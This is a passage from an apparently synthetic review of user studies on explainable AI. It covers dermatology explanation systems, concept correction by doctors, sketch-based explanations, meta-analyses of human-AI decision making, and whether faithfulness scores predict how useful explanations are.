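The conflict with the husky experiment may be smaller than it looks. Snow fills much of a photograph and is easy to name. Colin and colleagues' participants could also check their guesses against many of the classifier's predictions. Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to judge whether a model was fit for use, which also depends on how much a suspicious pattern worried them.

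### Do explanations improve doctors' diagnoses?

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two features that doctors recognize as signs of it. The system then lists those features and outlines them on the image. 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with its explanations as well.

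Balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and moles equal weight, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when clinicians saw the system's diagnosis. Adding explanations raised it only to 73.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did significantly increase clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Trust rose more when the system's explanation overlapped with the clinician's own, which suggests that trust depended on plausibility.

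Clinicians also agreed with the system more often when they saw explanations, 79.5% of the time compared with 77.1%. When the system was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9% with explanations. The second increase was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with over-reliance.

A follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find better diagnoses. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Performance improved for 34 of them, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also paused more often when explanations were on the screen (16.7 fixations per image instead of 14.2 in cases where they agreed with the system).

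The gain may come from a second look at the images rather than from the explanations, because everyone saw the same images twice and always saw the explanations the second time. The researchers could have tested this by reversing the order for half of the dermatologists, or by showing some of them the diagnosis without an explanation both times. The two studies also had different results on who benefits. In the first, clinicians with more experience of examining skin images gained slightly more from explanations, while in the second, the researchers found no link with experience.

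The follow-up also doesn't establish whether the explanations are faithful. To improve accuracy, Chanda and colleagues had added an output layer for the diagnosis and trained it partly on images without annotated features. A dermatologist might benefit from seeing a real warning sign outlined even if the model's diagnosis depended on something else.

### When people correct the concepts

Koh and colleagues simulated experts who always corrected a concept bottleneck model with the recorded true values. Furby and colleagues tested real people. In one experiment, 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a model that had been right on 70% of those images. All the doctors saw the model's concept scores and could change them with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

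Seven of the doctors made 93 changes to the concept scores, and only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. Most of the changes improved the accuracy of the scores or left it about the same, but they did not generally improve the diagnoses. One likely reason is that the model weighted the concepts differently from the doctors, so a correction that seemed important to a doctor could have little effect. The simulations, which corrected many concepts at once, gave much more encouraging results.

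Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis 81.8% of the time when they made no changes and 65.6% of the time when they did. The second figure is closer to the model's actual accuracy. Furby and colleagues conclude that making corrections helped doctors trust the model to the right extent, but doctors could equally have moved the sliders because they already doubted the diagnosis.

The doctors who saw both saliency maps and concepts were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who saw only concepts. With six doctors in each group, this difference was not statistically significant. Still, a map and a list of concepts may work better together, since the map can show where the model detected each concept.

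The second experiment involved 104 lay people who played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Some players saw only the suggested move, some also saw concepts, such as the total value of the player's cards, and some could change the concepts as well. Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than those who saw only a suggestion (p = 0.042), but the evidence is weak because the test was one-sided and was one of several. Being able to change concepts did not significantly improve play further, and fewer than half of the players who could change them did so.

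### Sketches instead of heat maps

Another way to combine location and meaning is to draw the concepts. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model to recognize facial expressions from concepts such as raised eyebrows. It makes a saliency map for each concept, extracts lines from the important parts of the photograph, and adjusts the strokes until the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted label.

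In the main experiment, 176 lay people saw each picture for 33 to 167 milliseconds and then chose one of six expressions. People did worst with saliency maps shown without the photograph. At 33 milliseconds, they identified the predicted expression better from the sketches than from the photograph, though simple outlines of the face had the same advantage. At longer durations, people who saw these sketches recalled more of the relevant concepts than people who saw heat maps, outlines or ordinary sketches.

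These results show that sketches communicate quickly, but not that they help people judge whether the model is right. The method pulls each sketch towards the predicted label, so a sketch for a wrong prediction might make the mistake look more convincing. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether people could spot errors. They also had no group that read the concepts as words, so the experiment can't show whether the results came from the drawings or the concepts. A smaller study of skin images had ten lay participants describe what they saw, but did not measure accuracy.

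### Decisions across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Nguyen and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Lay people know everyday objects well and improved on the classifier's decisions about them, but most know little about dog breeds and made its decisions about those worse. As models improve, the AI will more often be better than the people using it, and explanations will have to help people recognize correct answers so they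 don't override them.

Explanations can still help in some tasks, despite this average. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) distinguishes how much explanations could improve decisions from how much they do. It reanalyses two experiments in which people used AI to detect deceptive texts or judge a text's sentiment. Ideal use of the information that explanations can draw out of the text would have raised accuracy by roughly 10% in one task and 15% in the other, compared with seeing only the AI's prediction. In the deception task, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

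This distinction is useful for diagnosing why an explanation fails to help people. Training or a better display might help if people overlook useful information in the explanation, but a clearer display won't help if the explanation contains nothing that could improve a decision.

Results also depend on the type of measurement. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, understanding and performance. It also describes a study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder to judge how well an AI system performed. A bad explanation can therefore be worse than none, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge suggested.

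### Learning from the model

An explanation might help people even after they stop using the model. A trainee who sees which part of a leaf or a scan matters could learn to recognize it without the model. The leaf experiment comes close to testing this, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new images without maps. But the researchers scored the answers against the classifier's predictions, not the true plant families, so the result shows that people learned about the classifier more than about plant families.

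People also need feedback on whether their decisions were right, but few experiments provide it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies of people working with AI that gave such feedback during the main task. Only four included AI explanations, and their tasks were as different as predicting re-arrest, classifying beer reviews and labelling images, so there is too little evidence to say which type of explanation best helps people learn.

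A proper test of whether people learn from explanations would have one group practise with them and another without, then measure how accurately both groups work alone some time later. Without that later measurement, researchers can't distinguish learning from dependence on the explanations.

### Do faithfulness scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues compared how useful each of their six saliency methods was with its score on the deletion test, a measure of faithfulness. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and may have been slightly less so. On the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Low faithfulness doesn't explain why maps didn't help on the fox task either, because the deletion scores there were not unusual.

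This is good evidence against using deletion scores to choose maps for people. It doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because the deletion test is a flawed measure of faithfulness and the comparison had only six methods per task. A map may also reflect the network accurately but be too speckled to read. In the husky task, the simplest maps were the most useful.

Other studies that report a weak link between automatic scores and human performance used scores that mostly reflect plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues used three scores for how well a map matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. The HIVE study found almost no relationship between similar scores and people's confidence in a prediction. Plausibility therefore also seems to be a poor guide to usefulness.

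In the two experiments with maps made without the classifier, the usefulness of these maps depended on the task. When people had to judge whether a label was right, such a map worked about as well as Grad-CAM. The task was about the photograph, so anything that drew attention to the main object could help. When people had to predict the classifier's output, such a map gave no clear benefit, while Grad-CAM raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points in the husky task. Faithfulness therefore probably matters most when the task is to understand the model.

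### The gap for attention and descriptors

None of these image experiments tested whether raw attention weights help people. A direct test would show people the weights for some texts, then ask them to predict the model's output for new ones. The test would need a control group that saw equally convincing highlights from another source.

There is also little evidence that descriptors help people. The user studies by Elisha et al. and Parchami-Araghi et al. tested only whether people could make sense of the concepts. A useful experiment would give one group the descriptors for a frozen model, another group a saliency map and a third only the model's confidence, then ask all three to predict the model's answers and find its errors.
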